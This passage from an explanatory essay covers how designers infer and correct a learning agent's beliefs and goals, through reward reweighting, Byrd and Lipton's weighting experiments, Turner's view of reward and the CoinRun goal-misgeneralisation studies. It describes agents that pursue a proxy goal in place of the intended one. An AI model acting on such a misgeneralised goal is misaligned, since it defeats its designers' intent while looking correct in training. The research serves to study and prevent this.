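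The principal doesn't have to know the agent's model in advance. It can start with a list of candidates and use Bayes' rule to see which best explains the agent's choices. With about 300 candidates and 200 rounds of three decisions each, the principal found the right model. With one decision per round, it sometimes failed because the agent rarely or never reached some situations. If the right model wasn't on the list, the principal's estimate kept changing, and even small errors about the agent's model could lead to large losses.

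This works because Yılmaz and colleagues assume that the boat owner's difficulty doesn't arise. Their principal knows what each act costs the agent, and a payment is worth the same to the agent in every state, so only the agent's beliefs are unknown. The agent also never revises its model, so the principal doesn't have to predict how it will respond to news.

Karni's assumptions would in some respects be easier to meet for an AI system than for a skipper. His theorem requires preferences after every possible piece of evidence, but the skipper can hear only one announcement about z. A designer can run many copies of a program from the same starting point and give each copy different news. In a simulation, the designer also controls how often each piece of evidence appears in each state, so the likelihoods are known frequencies. The system still has to interpret the evidence in the same way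 as the designer, though, as the faulty logger example showed.

Bets are harder to arrange with an AI system than with the skipper, who already wants money and can read a contract and change his plans. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, its rule for choosing acts, can respond to it, and proposes measuring whether it can instead of assuming so. A planning program with an explicit utility function meets this condition easily, since the designer can enter a new payoff without changing the program's probabilities. A reward-trained system may need further training to take on a new payoff, and that could change what it believes as well as what it pursues. In that case, its choices before and after training would come from two different agents, whereas Karni's theorem compares the choices of a single agent.

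## Training on the wrong mix of situations and correcting the rewards

A designer who can't write a new payoff into a finished system can still change the rewards it gets in training. The correction factor still depends on q, which nobody can read directly from such a system, but the designer can count how often each situation comes up in training and use that frequency instead.

A reward-trained system starts as a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. The training process puts it in one situation after another, scores what it does, and adjusts the settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution. Write R(π,s) for the average reward that a policy π, a rule for choosing acts, earns in situation s. Training on a mix q favours the policy with the highest value of

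Σ q(s) × R(π,s)

If the designer multiplies every reward earned in situation s by p(s)/q(s), the q cancels as it did for a single decision, and the total becomes Σ p(s) × R(π,s). This is what the policy would earn on the mix p, so the best policy is the same as if the designer had trained on p with ordinary rewards. The derivation doesn't involve the system's beliefs. Statisticians call this reweighting importance weighting, and use it to estimate an average for one population from a sample of another.

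Training also removes the difficulty of basing payoffs on things that nobody observes, such as the coin's bias. In a simulator, the designer chooses the coin, so the training program can apply the factors of 1.8 and 0.2 even though the system never observes which coin it has.

As before, the factor must depend on something the system's actions don't affect, and it can't help with a situation that never comes up in training.

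### A fault detector trained on too many faults

Suppose a factory trains a detector to raise an alarm when a machine's sound indicates a fault. Faults are rare, so the engineers collect recordings until half of the training set comes from faulty machines. On the factory floor, only 1% of machines are faulty. The correction factor is therefore 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for faulty machines and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for sound ones. The detector can receive one of three sounds.

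| | Quiet | Rattle | Screech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sound if the machine is faulty | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Probability of the sound if the machine is sound | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Probability of a fault, on the training mix | 9.5% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| Probability of a fault, on the factory floor | 0.1% | 5.7% | 85.8% |

The detector receives a reward of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. Without the factors, its best policy in training is to raise the alarm for a rattle or a screech. Among 10,000 machines on the floor, this policy would give about 505 false alarms and miss 10 of the 100 faults. With the factors, raising the alarm for a rattle gives an average reward of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.003 per training machine, while staying silent gives 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.98 = 0.0495. The best policy is then to raise the alarm only for a screech, which reduces the total from about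 515 errors to about 50, made up of 10 false alarms and 40 missed faults.

If the detector reports a probability and a person makes the decision, that person can apply the correction after training instead. Let r be the probability of a fault that the detector reports. The alarm is worth raising when 0.02 × r is greater than 1.98 × (1 − r), that is, when r is above 99%. When the detector reports 99% for a machine on the floor, the actual chance that the machine is faulty is 50%.

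The engineers must make only one of these corrections. If they train the detector to report probabilities with the factors in place, those probabilities already apply to the factory floor, so the threshold should be 50%. If they also imposed the 99% threshold, the detector would miss screeches.

### Frequencies and costs

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out the general rule for adjusting probabilities when the base rate changes. If faults make up a fraction b of the training set and a fraction b' of the machines in use, the rule multiplies the odds of a fault by b'/(1 − b') and divides them by b/(1 − b). For the detector, this divides the odds by 99. Like the correction for the coin, the rule assumes that only the prior is wrong. It gives wrong answers if extra noise on the factory floor makes the same machines sound different from the engineers' recordings.

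The severity of each kind of error enters the calculation in the same place as frequencies. Elkan points out that it can be right to act as if something improbable were true, for example by refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. If missing a fault is as bad as 50 false alarms, the detector should raise the alarm when the true odds of a fault are above 1 to 50, or above 66% on its own scale. If missing a fault is as bad as 99 false alarms, that threshold is exactly 50%, and the detector needs no correction. Training on too many faults therefore produces the same alarms as training on the right number and treating a missed fault as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

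Engineers can also change the number of training examples. Most learning methods use a threshold of 50%, and Elkan proves that moving it to t requires multiplying the number of negative examples, here the recordings of sound machines, by t/(1 − t). With t at 99%, the detector needs 99 times as many. The engineers could include each of these recordings 99 times, or give it 99 times the weight. If they have 5,000 recordings of each kind, they could instead discard all but about 51 of the recordings of faulty machines.

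Having proved this, Elkan advises against changing the proportions, which he argues has little effect on the standard methods of his time. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to it, and Elkan proves that under one good rule for choosing the tests, the class proportions don't affect which are chosen. Pruning, which removes tests that don't seem useful, can be too sensitive to the proportions. If all classes but one are rare, a standard program often prunes the tree until it assigns every example to the common class. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decision from the resulting probabilities. For methods that give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank examples in roughly the right order, he suggests finding the decision threshold by experiment.

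### How a mix of tasks becomes a prior

Elkan's advice requires a system that outputs usable probabilities, but many reward-trained systems output only actions. Still, if a system has trained on many related tasks, there are good reasons to expect it to behave as if it had a prior that matches the mix of those tasks.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They consider a network whose memory the training process resets at the start of each episode. The process then draws a task at random, without identifying it to the network, and the network makes observations and predicts or acts. Over many episodes, the process adjusts the network to lower its average loss.

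Suppose a network is trained to predict flips of the coin from the earlier example, with the fair coin in half of 1,000 training episodes and the biased coin in the other half. The first flip lands heads in about 250 episodes with the fair coin and 417 with the biased coin. In those 667 episodes, the second flip lands heads about 472 times, or 70.8% of the time. The network can't distinguish the two groups, so its best prediction after one head is a 70.8% chance of another. Bayes' rule with a prior of one half gives the same answer. The network never has to calculate a posterior, because the episodes that begin with a head already contain the two coins in the right proportions.

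If the correction counts each episode with the fair coin 1.8 times and each episode with the biased coin 0.2 times, the 250 fair-coin episodes count as 450 and the 417 biased-coin episodes as about 83. The best prediction after one head then falls to 55.2%, the same prediction a network would learn from nine fair coins for every biased one. A designer who can't edit a prior directly can set it by choosing the mix of training tasks or by weighting them.

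Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict flips of coins whose bias could take any value. An ideal Bayesian predictor for this task only has to count heads and tails. When plotted, the network's memory states formed a grid very similar to the one made by the possible pairs of counts, much as the theory predicts.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the ideal Bayesian behaviour. In ten tasks, networks predicted the next observation. In the other four, they repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, which requires deciding when to try the less familiar one. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and separate training runs that behaved differently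 at first converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the network and the ideal agent. They trained a translator to convert the memory states of one into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs. The ideal agent could stand in for the network very well. The network was a less accurate stand-in for the ideal agent, probably because it kept unnecessary details. For example, two heads and a tail give the same evidence about a coin in any order, but the network might store each order differently.

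These results cover small tasks with known solutions, and networks with enough capacity and training to find them. Mikulik and colleagues say that either condition may fail in more complex cases, and that more work is needed on what networks learn then. Ortega and colleagues add that this kind of learning can also arise unintentionally, when a system with limited memory learns from one long stream of data. The stream then acts as a series of tasks that nobody chose. Designers can't easily control what the system learns from these tasks, and they would also have trouble counting q.

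Changing probabilities can also substitute for changing utilities. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator should be cautious in the real world, and caution is usually expressed through the utility function. Ortega and colleagues suggest producing it instead by changing the mix of training tasks according to how well the agent does on each.

### Weights that fade during training

The derivation compares the best policies on two mixes, but it doesn't guarantee that a weighted training run will find the policy the designer wants. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that for large neural networks the weights often stop having an effect.

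In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the weights of the two classes between runs, from 256 times as much for dogs to 256 times as much for cats. After each stage of training, they counted how many test images the network classified as dogs. The weights had a large effect on this count early on, but after 1,000 passes through the training set, there was no clear relationship between the two.

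The networks had also come to label individual images similarly. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and found that on average 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among runs with the same weighting but different random starting points, 78% gave the same label.

Example weights have little lasting effect on a large network because it can classify every training example correctly. Weights matter when some mistakes are inevitable, since they determine which ones to avoid, but such a network doesn't have to make any. Training continues because the usual loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. When the network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is about e^(−m). Giving that example a weight of 256 has the same effect on its loss as reducing the margin by the natural logarithm of 256, about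 5.5. That matters a lot when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they have grown to 500.

Byrd and Lipton took the idea from proofs about simpler, linear networks, which end up with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That boundary depends on the examples' positions, not their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a more general theoretical account of the effect.

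A photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the mix, so the weights shouldn't change a good classifier's answer. But a rattle is ambiguous, so the fault detector's right response depends on how common faults are. Byrd and Lipton tested this kind of uncertainty by giving 5% of the training photographs the wrong label, so that even a perfect classifier couldn't be certain. The weights still made little difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones. A large network could do the same with the factory's recordings. Each rattle has its own background noise, so the network could memorise which ones came from faulty machines, leaving no trade-off for the factors to settle.

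Weights probably don't lose their effect in the networks that learned to behave like Bayesians. Ortega and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 episodes of ten flips each, and there are only 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips. The same opening flips recurred with different continuations, so no network could have predicted every flip correctly. Weights should keep their effect in a simulator that can always generate new episodes, and are most likely to lose it on a fixed set of examples that the system sees repeatedly.

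Byrd and Lipton tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Stopping early | The weights still have an effect |
| L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network settings | Restores part of the effect |
| Batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers | Some effect remained in one type of network, and vanished without it |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | No lasting effect |
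| Removing examples instead of weighting them | Clearly changes the network's answers |

The penalty on large settings presumably works because it keeps the margins small. But the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with p or q, and Byrd and Lipton could see no principled way to choose that size. Removing examples is safer, though the factory would have to discard nearly all its recordings of faults.

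The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Under the more extreme weights, the model's answers took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people normally stop after three or four. An engineer who follows the usual practice may therefore get much of the intended correction, but how much will depend on when training stops.

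### What later work adds

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the photograph experiment and got the same result, including that L2 regularisation partly restored the effect of the weights. Weights did help correct imbalances in smaller, traditional models.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why re-weighting helps early in training. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the common digits from each other by step 40 and the common from the rare by step 150, but it couldn't tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With re-weighting, it had made balanced progress on all of these distinctions by step 70.

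In a simplified model of a neural network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the training data. When common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about 3.2 times as long to learn the difference between two rare classes as between two common ones. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes these times equal, but the network reaches the same final solution with or without the weights. On this account, weights change the order in which a network learns, so the designer sees their effect only if training stops before the network has learned everything.

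Some training methods restore the effect of weights. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), earlier work found that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. The paper studies retraining only the last layer of a network when that layer is too small to fit every example. The network then has to make some mistakes, and the weights influence which ones. For larger models, the paper also describes the vector scaling loss, which adjusts the network's score for each class within the loss instead of multiplying the loss by a weight.

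Rescaling rewards to correct for the wrong mix of situations can also fail in language models, for a different reason. Many developers train these models with GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each compares with the others. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four are right and earn 1 each, while the others earn 0, the four results are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the designer multiplies all rewards for this prompt by 0.02, the average and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the results stay the same and the correction has no effect.

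*DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) leaves out the division for this reason. It multiplies rewards by a weight that is larger for subjects with fewer prompts, and tests three formulas for that weight. The most aggressive formula makes the weight inversely proportional to the subject's frequency, which amounts to choosing a p in which all subjects are equally common. *QoQ-Med* (2025) does something similar for a medical model, to stop common types of clinical data from crowding out rare but important ones.

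Both methods also give more weight to harder questions. That may be useful, but a question's difficulty depends on how good the model currently is, so the weights change during training and don't correspond to any fixed mix p. Weighting also has no effect on a prompt once the model has mastered it, because if all four answers are right, each reward's difference from the average is zero, and so is any multiple of it.

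### Searching for a reward that works

Sometimes a designer can't measure q. The factory might have bought its detector as a sealed unit from a supplier who won't say what it was trained on. The factory can still test the unit with different penalties and keep the ones that give the best results.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this approach a general form. They distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which someone else judges how well it did. In nature, fitness corresponds to reproductive success, and reward to things like the taste of sugar. For a particular agent, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average over the environments it might face:

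R* = the reward R that maximises Σ P(e) × F(R,e)

Here e is an environment, P(e) is its probability, and F(R,e) is the fitness the agent achieves there if it learns from R. Singh and colleagues searched for such rewards by brute force in small simulated worlds. Researchers have since used one of these worlds, Hungry-Thirsty, to test faster search methods.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) applied the idea to design. A designer usually gives an agent the designer's own goal as its reward, and an ideal agent couldn't do better with any other. But they argue that a limited agent can serve the designer's goal better by pursuing a different one, so choosing its reward is an optimisation problem in its own right. A wrong prior is one such limitation, and planning only a few steps ahead is another. The search for a reward treats both in the same way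 because it depends only on the agent's results.

Suppose the sealed detector still assumes that half of all machines are faulty, but the factory doesn't know this. The penalty for a missed fault is 1, and the factory tries four penalties for a false alarm. It tests each on 10,000 machines, 100 of them faulty, and counts all errors equally.

| Penalty for a false alarm | Sounds that set off the alarm | False alarms | Missed faults | Total errors |
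|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rattle, screech | 505 | 10 | 515 |
| 10 | Screech | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | Screech | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000 | None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The search finds the right behaviour without anyone learning what probabilities the detector assigns. But it can't choose between penalties of 10 and 100, because any penalty between 6 and 600 would give 50 errors. The correction factors give a penalty of exactly 99.

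Suppose the factory sets the penalty at 10 and later lets the detector listen to each machine twice. If the two sounds are independent, two rattles multiply the odds of a fault by 36. The detector starts from even odds, so it puts the odds at 36 to 1 and raises the alarm because 36 is more than 10. The true odds are 36 to 99. Among 10,000 machines, about 25 without a fault and only 9 with one will rattle twice, so the detector should have stayed silent, as it would have with a penalty of 99 or 100.

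The tuned penalty worked for every sound the factory had tested but failed on an untested combination. To find the error, the factory would have needed a test with evidence of intermediate strength. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because penalties of 10 and 100 lead to the same decision on every individual sound. Searching for the right penalty also requires a safe place to try bad rewards, because one of the four penalties led the detector to miss every fault.

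### Whether the reward becomes the system's utility

The discussion so far has treated the multiplied reward as the changed utility u'. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is the wrong way to think about reward. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are, whereas a reward changes the system by making whatever it just did more likely in similar situations. This process doesn't require the system to want the reward or even to represent it.

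In Turner's example, an AI learns to put rubbish in a bin, and a person presses a button to reward it each time it does. The AI is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins as it works, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. If it later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because its training never strengthened that behaviour. It might even avoid pressing the button, because the reward would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up.

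Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that pursue it, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an AI earns its reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching goals and reaching red things. He also notes that evolution selected for the spread of genes without making this the aim of the animals it produced.

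Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks they have little bearing on real systems because they assume that the learner explores everything. A learner that did so would inevitably discover that cocaine is rewarding and cross the world to get some. Real agents don't try every action, and some would destroy themselves if they did.

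Turner limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without giving it a model to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports a reply by the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This seems right for a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest. Such a program uses its reward just as the fruit farm's controller uses its table of penalties. Language models are harder to classify. Turner says he hadn't analysed reward training that starts from a language model, which has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and so already has thoughts about reward that the new training could strengthen.

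*Two notions of a goal: target states vs. success metrics* suggests that the word "goal" causes some of the disagreement. It can mean the state an agent acts to bring about, or the standard used to judge the agent in training. The two separate when training ends, because the system keeps acting but is no longer adjusted. In a system that keeps learning, as people do, action and adjustment continue together.

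If Turner is right, the correction still works in training, but for a different reason. In the simplest policy gradient method, each episode changes the system's parameters by an amount proportional to the reward. On average, situation s contributes its frequency q(s) times the update from one episode in s. When the designer multiplies the reward by p(s)/q(s), the contribution becomes p(s) times the original update, which is what training on the mix p would have given. This holds at every step, whether or not training ever reaches the best policy, but only on average. A rare situation with a large factor will occasionally produce large updates where the right mix would have produced frequent small ones.

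On this view, shrinking the fault detector's rewards for faults to 0.02 makes it learn less from each fault, but doesn't reduce how much faults matter in its utility function. It should end up much like a detector that had met fewer faults. Its designer tried to offset a wrong prior by changing the utility, and may have changed the prior instead. Nobody could tell from the detector's alarms during training which of the two had changed.

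Turner's example of the red object shows a problem that no choice of the factors p(s)/q(s) can correct. If the goal is red in every training situation, a system that seeks the goal and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in each situation, and multiplying both rewards by the same factor keeps them equal.

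## The CoinRun agent: a wrong belief or a wrong goal

The best-known experiment on two goals that earn the same reward in training uses the position of a coin, whereas Turner's example used a colour. CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and hitting an obstacle kills the character.

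Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they revised the paper in 2022, they called this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to use them for something other than what its training rewarded. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

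### How often the agent missed the coin

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same amount of training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. Agents trained with more of these levels ignored the coin less often in the test. Random placement in just 2% of levels seems to have cut these failures to about a third, although the character then died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

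Reweighting the original levels couldn't have done this, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. The designers had to add levels with the coin in other places.

### Two agents with the same training record

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the usual reading of the experiment, that the agent learned the goal of reaching the end of the level. But an agent whose goal was to get the coin, and which had learned that the coin is always at the end, would have done just as well in training. That agent would have the right goal but a prior that was wrong for the test levels.

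Let q be the probability an agent assigns to the coin being at the end of the level, and suppose getting what it wants is worth 1. Going to the end is worth q to an agent that wants the coin and 1 to an agent that wants to reach the end. After 100,000 levels q is practically 1, so the two agents make the same choices for different reasons. They should behave differently once they see that the coin is somewhere else.

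| Situation | Wants the coin, expects it at the end | Wants the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin elsewhere, out of sight | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin elsewhere, in view | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end |
| At the end, with no coin there | Turns back to search | Stays |

The difference matters because a designer only has to show an agent whose goal is the coin where the coin is, but has to give the other agent a new goal. People consider both kinds of explanation for each other's behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained why an agent walked to one doughnut shop by saying that it preferred that shop or didn't know another one was open.

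An agent whose goal was the coin wouldn't need to be very sure that an object was the coin before making a detour to reach it. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 20-step detour would reduce the reward it expected at the end by about 2%. It should therefore take the detour if it thinks the object has more than about a 2% chance of being the coin.

Suppose the agent that wants the coin learned in training to assign a probability of 1 in 100,000 to the coin being away from the end, and it thinks fake coins appear in one level in a million. If it sees something there that looks like a coin, it should believe by 10 to 1 that the coin is real. But if it thinks fakes appear in one level in a hundred, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the coin is fake, and it should run past. If it assigned zero probability to the coin being elsewhere, it would run past whatever it saw. The test therefore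 separates the two agents only if the one that wants the coin interprets the evidence roughly as we do.

On this test, the trained agent looks like one that wants to reach the end of the level. *CoinRun* also describes an agent, trained by a method called ACE, that kept learning on the test levels without any reward information. It went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. We would expect this from an agent that wanted the coin and only needed to learn where it could be. But ACE is a different training method, so we can't infer from its success what the standard agent wanted.

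### What the agent can see and remember

The agent may not perceive the coin as separate from the end wall. The coin always appeared next to that wall in training, so a network could learn to recognise only the two together. If so, running past a coin doesn't show that the agent believes the coin is elsewhere or that it doesn't want the coin.

Koch and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained the agent using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training adjusts the actor with the help of the critic's estimates, but the actor doesn't use them when it plays. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. In a second game, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze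 and then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went for the star, so it had apparently learned to look for something yellow.

The actor's behavior also didn't match the critic's estimates. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. An agent that wanted to reach the wall would have stopped. One could say the critic has a wrong belief, since it is trained to predict reward and it predicts a reward that won't come. The actor may have no goal at all, only a habit of moving right. If reward just strengthens whatever the system did before receiving it, as Turner argues, a habit like this is unsurprising.

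According to the settings Koch and colleagues list, the network had no memory and saw one frame at a time. Once the coin was off the screen, the agent couldn't remember passing it. It could have learned a fixed rule for turning back at an empty wall, but it couldn't update a belief during a level. It's therefore fair to expect the agent to go for the coin only while the coin is in view.

Koch and colleagues count a system as having a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. To make this more precise, they compared how well two families of explanations predict artificially generated paths across a grid. In one family, an agent heads for some square, and in the other, a "device" uses a fixed rule to choose each move from what is in front of it. For a path that led to where the goal used to be, the method put the probability of an agent at 99.99%. For a path that wandered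 at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the probability was only 6.7%. But the agents in the first family differ only in their goals, not their beliefs, so the method can't distinguish an agent that wants a certain square from one that wrongly expects to find something else there.

A wrong belief is a less plausible explanation in their game of keys and chests, where an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It could see the maze, so it probably didn't still believe that chests were plentiful. It also sometimes tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and no belief about the number of chests explains that.

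### Making rare levels count

More recently, researchers have mostly studied how to prevent the failure, without deciding between the two accounts. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. They prove that training can leave the mouse heading for the corner even if the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, as long as this is rare enough.

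Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 per maze on average. If training only guarantees a result within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after training, the same mouse could lose 0.9 per maze on average.

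The correction factor would help here, because the important mazes are rare but do occur in training. It would multiply rewards by 900 in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner and by about 0.1 in the others, which would raise the expected reward lost by ignoring the cheese in training from 0.001 to 0.9. But to know which mazes to reweight, the designer would already have to suspect that the mouse might learn to seek the corner.

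Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need this knowledge. It uses regret, the difference between what a policy earns in a maze and what the best policy could earn there. An adversary keeps choosing mazes where the mouse's regret is high, which in effect changes q, and the mouse trains on those mazes. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the mouse will be within ε of the best result on any mix of the mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on a fixed mix, though they sometimes failed too.

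The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the revealing mazes and the reward is correct in them. It also doesn't show whether the training corrects a belief or a goal, because a mouse that wanted the cheese and one that wanted the corner would both have to change their behaviour to meet it.

Some agents have separate parts for beliefs and goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that generate possible targets and estimate which ones they can reach. Such an agent may pursue an impossible target because it wrongly estimates that it can reach it, and an observer may conclude that the agent has the wrong goal. The paper argues that correcting these estimates reduces failures of both skill and goal.

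Designers can also read the policy if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies. In one case study, an agent learned to reach a goal square on a grid with lava, but its tree showed that it hadn't learned the real task. As expected, it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The tree contains only tests and moves, so a designer can predict this failure without attributing beliefs or goals to the agent.

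### Recovering an agent's model of the world

An observer who knew an agent's goal would have a much better chance of working out its beliefs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that take a goal as input and can achieve many different goals. They prove that an observer can use such an agent's choices alone to recover a model of how the world responds to its actions.

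Suppose an agent playing a game lands safely on 70% of its jumps across a gap. If it falls, it can climb out and try again. An observer asks the agent to make ten jumps and achieve one of two goals, either at most r safe landings or more than r. The agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing. The observer then repeats the request with different values of r.

| r | Chance of at most r landings | Chance of more than r landings |
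|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent pursues "more than r" until r reaches 7 and then switches. The observer can work out from this switch alone that the chance of landing is between about 65% and 74%. With 100 jumps, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

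√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.11. Raising n to 201 halves it. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is about 0.022, more than twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may know little about rare events.

The failure rate also covers some of the odd preferences that make beliefs hard to infer. Suppose the agent likes landing safely, and so values "more than r landings" twice as much as "at most r". With ten jumps, it switches at 8 instead of 7. An observer who didn't know about this preference would put the chance of landing at 74% to 84%, which is an as-if belief like Mr. Smith's. With 100 jumps, the agent switches at 72 instead of 70, and the observer's estimate is about 72%. The error shrinks because the preference only doubles the value of one option, while the odds between the options change quickly as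 r moves away from the expected number of landings. This agent never accepts less than half the best available chance of success, so it satisfies the theorem's condition with δ at 0.5.

The theorem also requires that the environment have a finite number of states, that the agent be able to get from any state to any other, that the probabilities not change over time, and that the agent see the whole state. The agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal, because the proof uses only a small set of them. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee was uninformative. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

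Because the theorem measures success in the real world, it recovers the world's true probabilities. An agent with badly wrong beliefs about how its actions work wouldn't succeed often enough for the theorem to apply. To find a wrong q, the observer must instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers the agent's own model. An agent that wrongly thought it would land half the time would switch at r = 5, and the observer would estimate its belief at 45% to 55%. Karni's theorem identifies an agent's probabilities from bets, while this procedure uses goals that the agent must be willing to adopt.

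### Agents with narrow training

The CoinRun agent doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody can give it a different goal, because its only input is the screen. The theorem also covers only environments that the agent sees in full, and the agent's disputed belief is about the location of an unseen coin.

Richens and colleagues prove that some agents need no model. If an agent pursues only goals that its next action can achieve, an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. An agent that always jumps at the gap might do so whether it lands 70% or 99% of the time. An agent can also have a good model and still fail at long goals because it plans badly. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model,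 not that the agent uses one to plan.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent does have a model and examines how much its behaviour in one environment reveals about its choices in another. Its example is a medical AI whose goal is for patients to do well and which has learned exactly how often each treatment works. In its training environment, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Both work better for patients with good blood pressure. The AI then encounters patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

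| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, in reality | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, on another model that fits the same data | 80% | 40% |

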